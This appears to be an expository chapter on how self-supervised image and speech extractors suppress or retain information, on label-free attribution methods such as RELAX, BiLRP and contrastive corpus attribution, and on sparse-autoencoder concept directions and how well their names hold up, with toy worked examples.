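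Longer training does not necessarily make an extractor encode more characteristics of an image. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that, for characteristics with suitably uniform distributions, an extractor can reach the lowest possible loss while either ignoring a given characteristic or encoding it fully. They also trained 33 extractors on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, and found that those with a lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture.

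Lowering the temperature, or choosing comparison images that were harder to tell apart, made the extractor encode shape and texture better but colour worse. A second result from Robinson and colleagues explains this trade-off. An extractor that minimises the loss has to suppress any characteristic that the right and wrong candidates all share, since it can't help to separate them. Their remedy shifts the vectors during training to make each comparison harder, and it improved the encoding of all three characteristics. On medical images from a study of lung disease, it raised the R² for a breathing measure from 0.566 to 0.615, with smaller gains on most other outcomes.

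Recent papers still report feature suppression. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that a random patch in the corner of each image, covering a ninth of its area, substantially reduced the information linear probes could recover from SimCLR's vectors. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links suppression in CLIP to the finding that images with different meanings can get unreasonably similar vectors.

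However, papers define suppression differently. Robinson and colleagues call a characteristic suppressed if the vectors have the same distribution whatever its value, so no probe could read it. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), on blood-cell images, uses a weaker test. It counts a characteristic as suppressed if the best linear readout leaves any error, even when the vector still determines the characteristic. Most of the experiments above used linear probes, so they don't show whether the vectors kept any information about the suppressed characteristic.

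### A speech model that lost track of emotion

The choice of training data can also suppress information. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, studied a model that places recordings and written descriptions in a shared vector space. Adding a large amount of read and spoken-word speech to its training data raised its accuracy at recognising single words from 13.3 to 89.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion from 34.8 to 21.1 per cent.

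Tonmoy found 29,428 recordings with emotional captions, but further training on them left emotion recognition at 21.0 per cent. The model can match a caption such as "a man yelling and ducks in the background" to its clip by the ducks alone, without using the tone of voice. Training on only 7,442 clips from another collection, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotional tones, raised emotion recognition to 50.8 per cent. When two clips contain the same sentence, the model has to use the tone of voice to match each one with its caption.

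To test this explanation, Tonmoy kept the 29,428 recordings and replaced their 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotional tone. Over three training runs, emotion accuracy averaged 31.0 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent with the original captions. Word recognition fell slightly, from 93.0 to 90.3 per cent, as would be expected from Robinson and colleagues' second result.

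The main emotion test also used actors speaking matched sentences, which probably overstates how well the method works. On improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4 to 22.3 per cent. All these scores come from comparing a recording's vector with the vectors of candidate words, without training a probe. Emotion might still have been readable from the recordings' vectors even if they no longer matched the vectors of the words for it.

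### Characteristics that survive

*Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a picture's SimCLR vector shows that it has been blurred or recoloured. It would not if contrastive training removed whatever the alterations changed. The researchers applied 30 transformations to ImageNet photographs, including blur, noise, hue shifts, overlaid icons and imitations of artistic styles. A small neural network then had to identify the transformation, if any, from the vector alone. Guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

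In a harder test, the probe learned broad categories and had to recognise kinds of noise and artistic styles it had never seen. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CAN combines masking with contrastive learning, and ALIGN is an image-text model like CLIP.

| Extractor | 30 known transformations | Unseen noise | Unseen styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 98.3 | 86.3 | 49.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | 97.7 | 94.7 | 28.9 |
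| ALIGN | 96.7 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
| CLIP | 96.5 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| Trained on object labels | 94.1 | 61.1 | 41.9 |
| SimCLR | 93.1 | 59.6 | 54.3 |

The training objective does affect what the vectors encode. SimCLR came last on the known transformations, mostly because of errors on hue, brightness and saturation. It misclassified 45 per cent of the pictures with one particular hue shift as originals. But its vectors revealed blur about as well as the others did, even though SimCLR's training also blurred images at random. CAN, SimCLR and the masked autoencoder used the same training images and network design, so comparisons among these three best isolate the effect of the objective.

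SimCLR's projection head explains much of this. The loss applies to the head's output, but users take the vector from just before the head. A linear probe identified the transformation 88.2 per cent of the time from that earlier vector and 72.2 per cent of the time from the projected one. A large enough probe raised the score for the projected vector to 82.8 per cent, so that vector still held some information that the linear probe missed.

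Rashtchian and colleagues chose transformations that a trained person could spot, and the extracted features might not preserve subtler ones. Detecting that a picture's hue has been shifted is also a different task from identifying the original colour of a car in it.

### The colour of a grey banana

A vector can carry information about colour even when the picture has none. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected pictures of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. They turned the pictures grey, evened out the brightness, and trained linear probes on the vectors of five extractors to predict which of ten colours was typical of the object. They tested each probe on kinds of object absent from its training, so it could not rely on memorising that bananas are yellow.

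Using each extractor's best layer, the probes scored 43.8 per cent on DINOv2, 42.4 on SigLIP (trained on images and captions), 41.5 on CLIP, 40.3 on a masked autoencoder and 40.2 on Swin-V2 (a network of a different design). Always giving the most common answer would score 14.0 per cent. Each extractor's figure is uncertain by several points, which is more than the gaps between them, so these results give no reason to think that captions are needed. With the colours left in, the same probes scored roughly 76 to 82 per cent.

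To test whether the shades of grey still carried some trace of the original colour, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva also converted pictures of wrongly coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to grey. Probes predicted the false colour barely better than always guessing the most common answer would, but they could still predict the object's typical colour. That prediction must therefore come from the kind of object, or from textures and materials that go with certain colours.

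This matches the simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, but with real photographs. Recolouring images during training can discourage an extractor from encoding their actual colour, but a classifier can still guess the colour from shape and texture, which recolouring helps the extractor keep.

### The layer matters too

In the same study, typical colour became harder to read in the last layers of several extractors, most clearly in the masked autoencoder. The final layers may specialise in the training task and become less useful for other tasks.

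In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) examined this with more than 144,000 linear probes. Most of these extractors are transformers, networks whose layers each consist of several steps. The researchers took vectors after eight of these steps. For 15 vision models and 18 sets of images, they compared the best place to take the vector with the usual one, the end of the last layer.

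The difference depended on the images. In a DINOv2 model with 307 million weights, the best location added 0.1 points on photographs of flowers, where accuracy was already 99.6 per cent. On quick hand drawings it added 8.4 points to 59.6. On microscope images of cells, accuracy rose from 4.8 to 10.2 per cent. Across the 18 image sets, the gain tended to be larger where the usual vector did worse (a rank correlation of 0.87). When the experimenters trained a head on clean pictures and tested it on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse.

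These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues used the test results to pick the best location. Always taking the vector from inside the last layer improved accuracy in 63.7 per cent of cases and captured about 42 per cent of the possible gain. Vectors from that point are usually longer than the standard ones, which may explain part of the improvement. In language models, the best location was typically 50 to 70 per cent of the way through the network.

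Further training can also move information between layers. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva probed Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, two systems built by joining a CLIP extractor to a language model and training them further. Objects and their typical colours became harder to read from the extractor's vectors, but probes could read them again in the layers after it. The extractor in a third system, PaliGemma, showed no such change.

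### How far the recipe predicts the representation

The alterations applied to training images predict which characteristics a network will encode less well, but not how much less. SimCLR recolours its training images and, as expected, is weak on hue, saturation and brightness, yet it does well on blur even though it also blurs those images. When two characteristics are shared between views, the network tends to favour the easier one. In the experiments of Robinson and colleagues, this was colour, which a linear probe could already read well from an untrained network. Probing an untrained copy might therefore show in advance which characteristic training will favour, though none of these studies tested this.

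Tonmoy proposed using only a collection's captions to forecast whether it will teach the model emotion. In random groups of 128 clips, 55.6 per cent of those from the actors' collection shared their exact caption with another clip, compared with 3.8 per cent of the clips with varied emotional captions. Only the actors' collection taught the model emotion. Tonmoy first tried grouping clips with similar captions, which should also have made the scenes less useful for telling clips apart, but emotion accuracy was 22.2 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent for random groups. Accuracy improved only when many clips had identical captions. The forecast is based on four collections and one model.

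A training recipe is a poor guide to what information a feature vector lacks. Altering images during training can make a property harder to read from the vector, but a larger probe may still recover it, or it may be readable from an earlier layer or inferred from a correlated property. A hospital that wants to know whether its vectors reveal which scanner produced an image has to probe them on its own images, at the layer its classifier will use.

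## Explaining a representation when there is no label to explain

A probe can only test for characteristics that someone has labelled. Attribution methods instead score each input feature, such as a pixel, word or table column, by how much it contributed to the output for a particular input. But most of them explain a single number, such as the probability of pneumonia, whereas a representation has hundreds of numbers with no given meaning.

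Explaining one coordinate would tell a user little, and averaging the explanations of all 768 is hardly better. The average of the 768 gradients is the gradient of the average coordinate, and this gradient changes when the axes rotate, even though a rotation can leave every decision unchanged. Researchers therefore first compute a more useful number, usually a similarity between two representations, and explain that. The number they choose determines what the resulting scores measure.

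### Comparing an input with itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar hold the input x fixed and measure how well any other input x′ matches it:

g_x(x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. Since g_x returns one number, an ordinary attribution method can explain it at x′ = x. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the resulting scores label-free feature importance.

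The idea comes from classifiers. Instead of explaining only the most probable class, one could explain every class and weight each explanation by the probability of that class. For a representation, the coordinates take the place of the classes:

bᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · aᵢ(fⱼ, x)

Here aᵢ(fⱼ, x) is the importance of input feature i for coordinate j. Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that their explanation of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of the functions' explanations. For these methods, bᵢ equals aᵢ(g_x, x), so it is enough to compute one explanation instead of 768. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two widely used methods that compare an input with a baseline, are both linear.

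They are also complete, which means that their scores add up to the explained output minus a constant. It follows that

Σᵢ bᵢ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

The scores add up to the squared length of the representation minus a constant b₀ that depends on the baseline. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline input x̄, b₀ is ⟨f(x), f(x̄)⟩.

Take a toy extractor f(x) = (x₁, x₁ + x₂) and the input x = (1, 2), so that f(x) = (1, 3). Then

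g_x(x′) = 1·x′₁ + 3·(x′₁ + x′₂) = 4x′₁ + 3x′₂

With a baseline of zero, x₁ gets an importance of 4 × 1 = 4 and x₂ gets 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 10, which is 1² + 3².

A head that reads only the first coordinate outputs x₁, so x₂ has no effect on its decision, even though x₂ was the more important input for the representation. Another head might subtract the first coordinate from the second, which gives x₂ and makes x₁ irrelevant. An input that is important for the representation may therefore be irrelevant to a decision. Someone who wants to know why a pneumonia head flagged a patient has to explain that head's output.

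The scores also depend on the origin of the representation space. Suppose we add 9 to the first coordinate of every representation. A head can cancel this change by adjusting its constant, so every decision can stay the same. But f(x) is now (10, 3), and the importance of x₁ rises from 4 to 13 while the importance of x₂ stays at 6. A rotation leaves the scores unchanged because it preserves inner products.

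Crabbé and van der Schaar checked their scores on an autoencoder for handwritten digits, a model of heartbeat recordings and a SimCLR extractor. Replacing the highest-scoring input features with baseline values moved the representations much further than replacing random ones. They then used the scores to compare four encoders for digits. Three had learned to reconstruct, denoise or complete the pictures, and the fourth came from a classifier. The correlations between their maps of pixel importance ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, roughly the same as the correlation other researchers had found between where two people look in the same picture. The classifier's maps were at least as similar to the other encoders' maps as those were to each other.

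### Maps for single units

An inner product mixes all the coordinates, which would waste information if each coordinate had its own meaning. The training of some autoencoders encourages each coordinate, or unit, to follow one factor of variation, such as the position or size of a shape. Researchers call this disentanglement, and a constant β sets how strongly the training encourages it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of these autoencoders on handwritten digits and 120 on simple drawn shapes, using three values of β. For each unit, they made a saliency map, a picture of how much each pixel affects it. If disentanglement made the units easier to interpret, the maps of different units should have become less alike as β rose. The maps became slightly less alike on digits (a rank correlation of −0.15 between β and map similarity) but more alike on shapes (0.43).

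The maps were hard to interpret even in the autoencoders where they differed most. One unit's map covered the inside of one square but only the edges of a similar square. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that two factors can depend on the same pixels. For example, the edges of a shape reveal both its position and its size, so a unit that encodes position and a unit that encodes size could have nearly identical maps. Users still have to work out what information a unit gets from the pixels its saliency map highlights.

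### Hiding parts of the picture

RELAX, which Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues introduced in *RELAX* (2021), needs no access to the inside of the extractor. It hides random parts of a picture and records how much the representation changes. The importance of the pixel in row i and column j is

R_ij = E_M[ s(h, h̄) · M_ij ]

M is a random mask with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), h̄ is the representation of the masked picture, and s is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay close to that of the original picture when that pixel is visible.

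Suppose a picture has two halves and the four possible masks are equally common. The similarity to the original is 1 with both halves visible, 0.9 with only the left, 0.2 with only the right and 0.1 with neither. The average similarity is 0.95 over the masks that show the left half and 0.6 over those that show the right. The formula multiplies both averages by 0.5, the share of masks that show each half. A half with no effect would have an average of 0.55, the same as the average over all four masks. A positive score therefore does not by itself show that a half matters, and users have to compare scores within a picture.

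Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per picture, each made by enlarging a random 7-by-7 grid. They say this keeps the error of a score below 0.01 with 99 per cent probability, but by their own formula it only guarantees an error below about 0.03. Guaranteeing 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. *REPEAT* (2024) derives a new bound that requires fewer masks.

RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty, the variance of the similarity across the masks that leave it visible. In the example, the similarities are 1 and 0.9 with the left half visible, and 1 and 0.2 with the right half visible. The right half therefore gets a much higher uncertainty, although we know all four numbers exactly. This uncertainty reflects how much a region's effect depends on what else is visible, so using more masks would not remove it.

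RELAX only needs to run the extractor, so it can explain even hand-designed image features that involve no neural network. It can also reveal differences between extractors without labels. In a photograph of two birds, it assigned the inconspicuous bird in the background little importance for SimCLR's representation, but more for the representations of two other extractors. The user has to choose the masks, the replacement for hidden pixels and the similarity measure.

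The evidence that RELAX's maps are correct is weaker than its scores suggest. With SimCLR on one set of photographs, the most important pixel lay on a labelled object 68.7 per cent of the time, against 60.1 per cent for the best of three gradient methods. When 13 people each picked their preferred explanation for ten pictures, 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or a version that removes uncertain pixels. Both tests reward maps that highlight objects. But the extractor that von Kügelgen and colleagues trained with cropping alone encoded the background and missed the object, so a correct map for it would fail both tests. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) also notes that where objects are large and central, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame gets a near-perfect score on such tests without using the picture.

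RELAX no longer leads on measures like these. *LaFAM* (2024), which builds its maps from the network's internal activations, reports better results than RELAX on every measure it used, for two self-supervised extractors. It also found RELAX's maps noisy, especially for small objects.

When x′ = x, the cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1, so all its gradients are zero, and methods that multiply each input by its gradient give every pixel a score of zero. Nishankar and colleagues avoid this by treating the lengths of the vectors as constants. In the toy extractor, x₁ and x₂ then get scores of 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to the cosine of 1. They use the method to explain the similarity between a picture and its mirror image, which identifies the pixels that keep the representation stable when the picture is flipped.

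### Choosing what to compare with

Label-free importance and RELAX both measure how close an altered input stays to the original. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that people may not find this similarity meaningful. A pixel can get a high score because removing it turns a dog's representation into something like a cat's, or because removing it produces a vector that resembles no real picture. They ask the user for two sets of examples, a corpus C and a contrasting set F, the foil, and explain

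γ(x′) = (average of s(x′, c) over c in C) − (average of s(x′, v) over v in F)

In the toy extractor, let the corpus be the single input (1, −1), with representation (1, 0), and the foil be (0, 1), with representation (0, 1). We use inner products instead of cosines to keep the arithmetic simple. Then γ(x′) = x′₁ − (x′₁ + x′₂) = −x′₂. For the same input as before, (1, 2), x₁ now gets 0 and x₂ gets −2. x₂ pushes the representation away from the corpus and towards the foil, and x₁ makes no difference.

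Lin and colleagues prove that γ is the inner product of two vectors. The first is the input's representation, scaled to length 1. The second is fixed: it is the average of the corpus representations minus the average of the foil representations, with each representation scaled to length 1 before averaging. In effect, γ is a linear head whose weights come from averaging examples. If the corpus contains abnormal X-rays and the foil contains normal ones, the method explains a kind of abnormality score. A logistic regression trained on the same X-rays may have different weights, and would then need its own explanation.

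One of their tests measured how well attribution methods find the pixels that make a picture resemble a class it does not belong to, such as those that make a dog picture look like a cat. They restored a blurred picture's pixels in order of importance while a separately trained linear head estimated the probability of the other class. With SimSiam, a self-supervised extractor, that probability averaged 0.107 over the restoration when contrastive corpus attribution set the order, 0.070 when the order was random and 0.039 when RELAX set it. RELAX did worse than chance because it finds the pixels that preserve the dog's representation, which are not the ones that make it look like a cat. When the corpus came from the picture's own class, the two methods were much closer, with contrastive corpus attribution at 0.663 and RELAX at 0.630.

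With CLIP, a caption can serve as the corpus. Lin and colleagues used "This is a photo of a" followed by a noun to find the bicycle in a picture that also contained a car. They could also highlight a bee rather than the flower, or a mountain rather than the clouds, by using one caption as the corpus and another as the foil.

The choice of examples matters much more than their number, because the examples define the question being asked. In tests by Lin and colleagues, corpora of 20 or more examples gave similar results, and even a single example could work well. The method also produces scores when the extractor has learned nothing about the corpus, which they call a fundamental limitation. A probe could check for this beforehand.

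### Which part matches which

A single score per pixel cannot show which part of one picture matches which part of another. BiLRP scores pairs of input features instead. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start with a linear extractor f(x) = Wx, for which

⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = Σᵢₖ ⟨Wᵢ, Wₖ⟩ · xᵢ · x′ₖ

where Wᵢ is column i of W. Each term belongs to one feature of x and one of x′. If we compare the toy input (1, 2) with itself, the pair (x₁, x′₁) scores 2, the two mixed pairs score 2 each and (x₂, x′₂) scores 4. The total is again 10. Adding up the pairs that contain x₁ gives 4, and adding up those that contain x₂ gives 6, the same as the label-free importances.

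For deep networks, BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the value of one output and passes it back through the network, at each layer dividing it among the neurons below roughly in proportion to their contributions. BiLRP does this for each coordinate of both representations and combines the results:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(fₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(fₘ, x′)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every score for x by every score for x′, which gives a table of pairs. Eberle and colleagues prove that the entries in this table add up to the inner product if the network has no constant terms and uses ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Label-free importance is complete without such conditions. The user of BiLRP chooses the layer to compare and, for each layer, a constant γ that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

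To test BiLRP against known answers, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP recovered the matching pairs better than three simpler methods. They then applied it to VGG-16, a photograph classifier trained on labels, after removing its final layers. BiLRP showed that the network matched the eyes of two birds, as one would hope, but also a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In two video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick, part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which had not moved.

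Eberle and colleagues also used BiLRP to compare faces at two layers of a network. At the last layer of features, most of the similarity came from the eyes or nose, while at a middle layer it came from much more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had discarded details needed to tell people apart, and tested this with a linear classifier for 605 people. It was 62 per cent accurate on the middle layer and 19 per cent accurate on the last.

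Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) put it at two backward passes through the network for every coordinate, or 1,536 for a vector of 768. Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation by randomly projecting the features onto 100 dimensions. An alternative, Integrated Jacobians, extends Integrated Gradients to pairs and takes a similar amount of computation. Its exact version guarantees that the pair scores add up to the similarity, but it requires fine-tuning the extractor, so it explains a slightly different model. An approximate version works on any differentiable extractor. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes using Integrated Jacobians to score how well each word matches each patch of a picture in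 CLIP.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents FIxLIP, a method that needs only the outputs of the two encoders. It hides random patches of the picture and random words of the caption, then fits a regression that predicts CLIP's similarity score from which patches, words and pairs are visible. The user sets the probability that each patch or word stays visible. Lowering it tests more drastic removals but makes the inputs less natural. In one example, the strongest pair was the caption word "doll" and a patch showing the word "dollar".

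Baniecki and colleagues compared methods by combining four pictures into one and writing a caption that named all four objects. They measured how much of each explanation linked words to their own objects rather than to the others. Methods that give each patch and each word a single score got 0.28 to 0.37, where random scores would get 0.25, while pairwise methods got 0.81 to 0.92. With only one object, the gap was much smaller (0.61 to 0.70 against 0.73 to 0.83). A method that gives a patch the same score for every word cannot link it to a particular word, so the low scores with four objects reflect the form of the explanation. Such a map may still be adequate for a simpler question.

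*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) shows how to turn existing single-feature methods into pairwise ones. On the same kind of test, the converted methods often did better than methods designed for pairs, and they ran much faster.

### Pointing to training examples

An explanation can also point to training examples instead of parts of the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt two ways of doing this. The first estimates how removing an example from training would change the training loss on the new input, counting only changes to the extractor's weights and not to a decoder that engineers will discard. This does not extend easily to methods like SimCLR, whose loss depends on pairs of inputs. The second works with any extractor. It finds the training examples with the most similar representations, or a weighted mixture of examples that reproduces the new representation.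 In their tests, the top-ranked examples shared the new input's class far more often than the bottom-ranked ones, even though training had used no labels. But the importance of examples correlated only weakly between encoders trained on different tasks, at 0.06 to 0.12. Similarity also does not show that an example influenced training, since a picture the extractor had never seen could be just as similar. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) addresses influence more directly, by calculating how a chosen set of training examples shapes the representation space and tracing each new representation back to the most influential of them.

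## Naming the parts of a representation

A map of important pixels shows where an extractor found something in an X-ray, but not what it found. Another approach is to split the representation into parts and name each one. Individual coordinates rarely work as parts. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined all 384 coordinates of an extractor for microscope images of tissue and found that most mixed several properties. One was high for large cells, purple backgrounds and cells that were not elongated.

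Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the representation space, and the inner product v·h measures how far a representation h extends along it. They hope that some directions each correspond to a single characteristic.

### Directions from labelled examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues popularized this idea in 2018 with a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find a direction for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear probe to tell their representations apart. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the direction v.

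TCAV then measures how a class score g, such as the score for "zebra", responds when the representation moves slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇g(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Almost any direction has some effect on g, so the researcher repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones. The researcher trusts the result only if the score for stripes differs reliably from the scores for these random directions.

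TCAV suits deep classifiers better than the small heads described here. If the head is linear with weights w, its gradient points along w for every picture. S(x) then always has the same sign as w·v, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

Even that sign can be misleading. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, h = (c + n, n), where c is the size of the patient's heart and n is the brightness of the scan. The best linear classifier for c subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel n, so its direction is v = (0.71, −0.71). Now take a head that uses only the second coordinate, so w = (0, 1). Changing c alone has no effect on this head's score, because c appears only in the first coordinate. But w·v = −0.71, which under TCAV would mean that a larger heart lowers the score. The sign is wrong because the direction that best detects a characteristic can differ from the direction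 in which the representation moves when that characteristic changes.

### Dictionaries without labels

Like any probe, TCAV needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from unlabelled representations, and people name them afterwards. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The direction vectors d₁ to d_m make up the dictionary. The activations z₁ to z_m are the amounts of each direction in this input, and ReLU sets negative amounts to zero. The dictionary usually has more directions than the representation has coordinates. *SCALE* (2026), for example, uses 12,288 directions for tissue representations of 1,536 numbers, and treats each direction as a candidate concept.

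Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each input with few active directions. The directions must keep a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller.

The earlier example of three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows how adding ReLU to a linear probe gives answers that no purely linear readout could. If only the first arrow is active, with strength s, the inner products of h with the three arrows are s, −s/2 and −s/2, and ReLU turns these into the correct values, s, 0 and 0. The penalty makes the activations slightly too small, because minimising (s − z)² + λz gives z = s − λ/2. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest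 activations, as *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes.

A person or a model names a direction by looking at the inputs with the highest activations and describing what they share. Le and colleagues did this by eye for their tissue extractor and found directions for poorly differentiated carcinoma, mucin, blur and surgical ink.

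A reader who sees a direction labelled "surgical ink" may draw four conclusions, none of which follows from another: that the inputs activating it have something in common, that what they share is surgical ink, that the dictionary also lists everything else in the representation, and that a classifier which lowers its score for these images is relying on ink.

### Whether people can see what a direction responds to

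In older tests of coherence, people saw examples of what a direction responds to, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it. People can choose correctly by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the informative examples with nearly uninformative ones. For one network, participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

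Their own study replaced the choice between two pictures with two other tasks. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and selected the directions that mattered most to a linear head trained on ImageNet. For each direction, participants saw a synthetic picture that strongly activated it and nine photographs with heatmaps of where it was active. One group then clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph. Another group described the direction in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

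In the table below, a location score of 50 means a spot with average activation. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the image regions that activate the direction. Mismatched pairs score 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction were.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
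| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People did much better than chance for every model. All four general-purpose extractors scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. DINOv2 came last on location and agreement, yet people were more confident about its directions than about any other model's. A researcher who names directions by eye could easily be misled by how obvious the names feel.

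The size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different one, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, so their low ranking is the more reliable result. The photographs and the selection of directions both came from ImageNet, which may also favour networks trained to name objects.

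Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. The rank correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, which isn't statistically significant with six points but is hardly evidence against a trade-off. Directions that were active in a small part of the picture were easier to locate and describe, with rank correlations between locality and interpretability scores from 0.82 to 0.99 across the models. DINOv3, whose training encourages local detail, did much better than DINOv2 on location.

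Tests with people are slow, so researchers often use automatic measures of coherence. A common one, the monosemanticity score, measures how similar the representations of the pictures that activate a direction are. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues found that this score barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

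Olson and colleagues used a stricter criterion, agreement with WordNet, which arranges nouns by kind. They trained dictionaries on all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model and compared the ImageNet categories that activated each direction with WordNet's categories. The match was almost exact for 479 directions, including ones for whales and for warships. Only 6 random directions matched as well, and none of the model's own coordinates did. Training therefore finds groupings that chance rarely would. But the 479 were only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 directions, and a direction can be coherent without matching a WordNet category.

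### Whether the name is right

Naming part of a representation amounts to predicting how it will respond to new inputs. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions automatically in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They cut each picture into a grid of 16 squares and had one model describe every square in words. A language model received the descriptions for five strongly activating pictures, together with the activation in each square, and proposed a name. Then a language model received the name and the descriptions for ten other pictures, half of them chosen at random, and predicted the activation in every square. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

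They tried 27 combinations of extractor, image collection and autoencoder. The autoencoders reconstructed at least 89 per cent of the variance in every case, but the average naming score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43 and was largely unrelated to the monosemanticity score. The captions may partly explain the low scores, since a description of a square leaves out much of what is in it. In a survey of 16 people, covering two directions and 14 usable pictures, the correlation between people's scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that the procedure tracks human judgement.

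Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) got results that look better in a radiology study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained dictionaries on the representations that DINOv3 and BiomedParse, a medical extractor, produced for 909,873 CT and MRI images. A medical vision-language model then named each extractor's 100 most coherent directions, using five activating images per direction and facts such as the body part and the patient's age. A separate run of the same model picked the right name out of five for 83 of DINOv3's directions and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected from guessing.

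This is an easier test than predicting activations. The judge saw the same five images that the name was written for, and the wrong names belonged to randomly chosen other directions. The judge could pick "CT of the abdomen" over "MRI of the knee" even if the direction responds to something narrower, such as the liver. The images showed only normal anatomy, so the study could not test whether the dictionaries contain directions for disease. No radiologist checked the names, and Wesp and colleagues list such a check as a key next step.

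Klotz and colleagues tested the names given to directions by editing images. They used bird photographs that people had annotated with 312 attributes, and everyday scenes annotated with the objects in them. For each attribute, they found up to three directions whose activity best matched the annotations. They then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as adding spots to a bird's plain breast, or to remove one object from a scene. If a direction stands for spotted breasts, it should become active when the spots appear.

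Dictionaries that matched the annotations well did not always respond correctly to edits. On the bird pictures, one common type of dictionary matched the annotations better as it grew to 2,048 directions, but its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more directions that happen to occur alongside an attribute, perhaps because they respond to a species that has the attribute or to that species' usual background. Other types of autoencoder were steadier, and one kept improving up to 2,048 directions on the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. About a tenth of the bird edits that passed the automatic check failed a later blind inspection.

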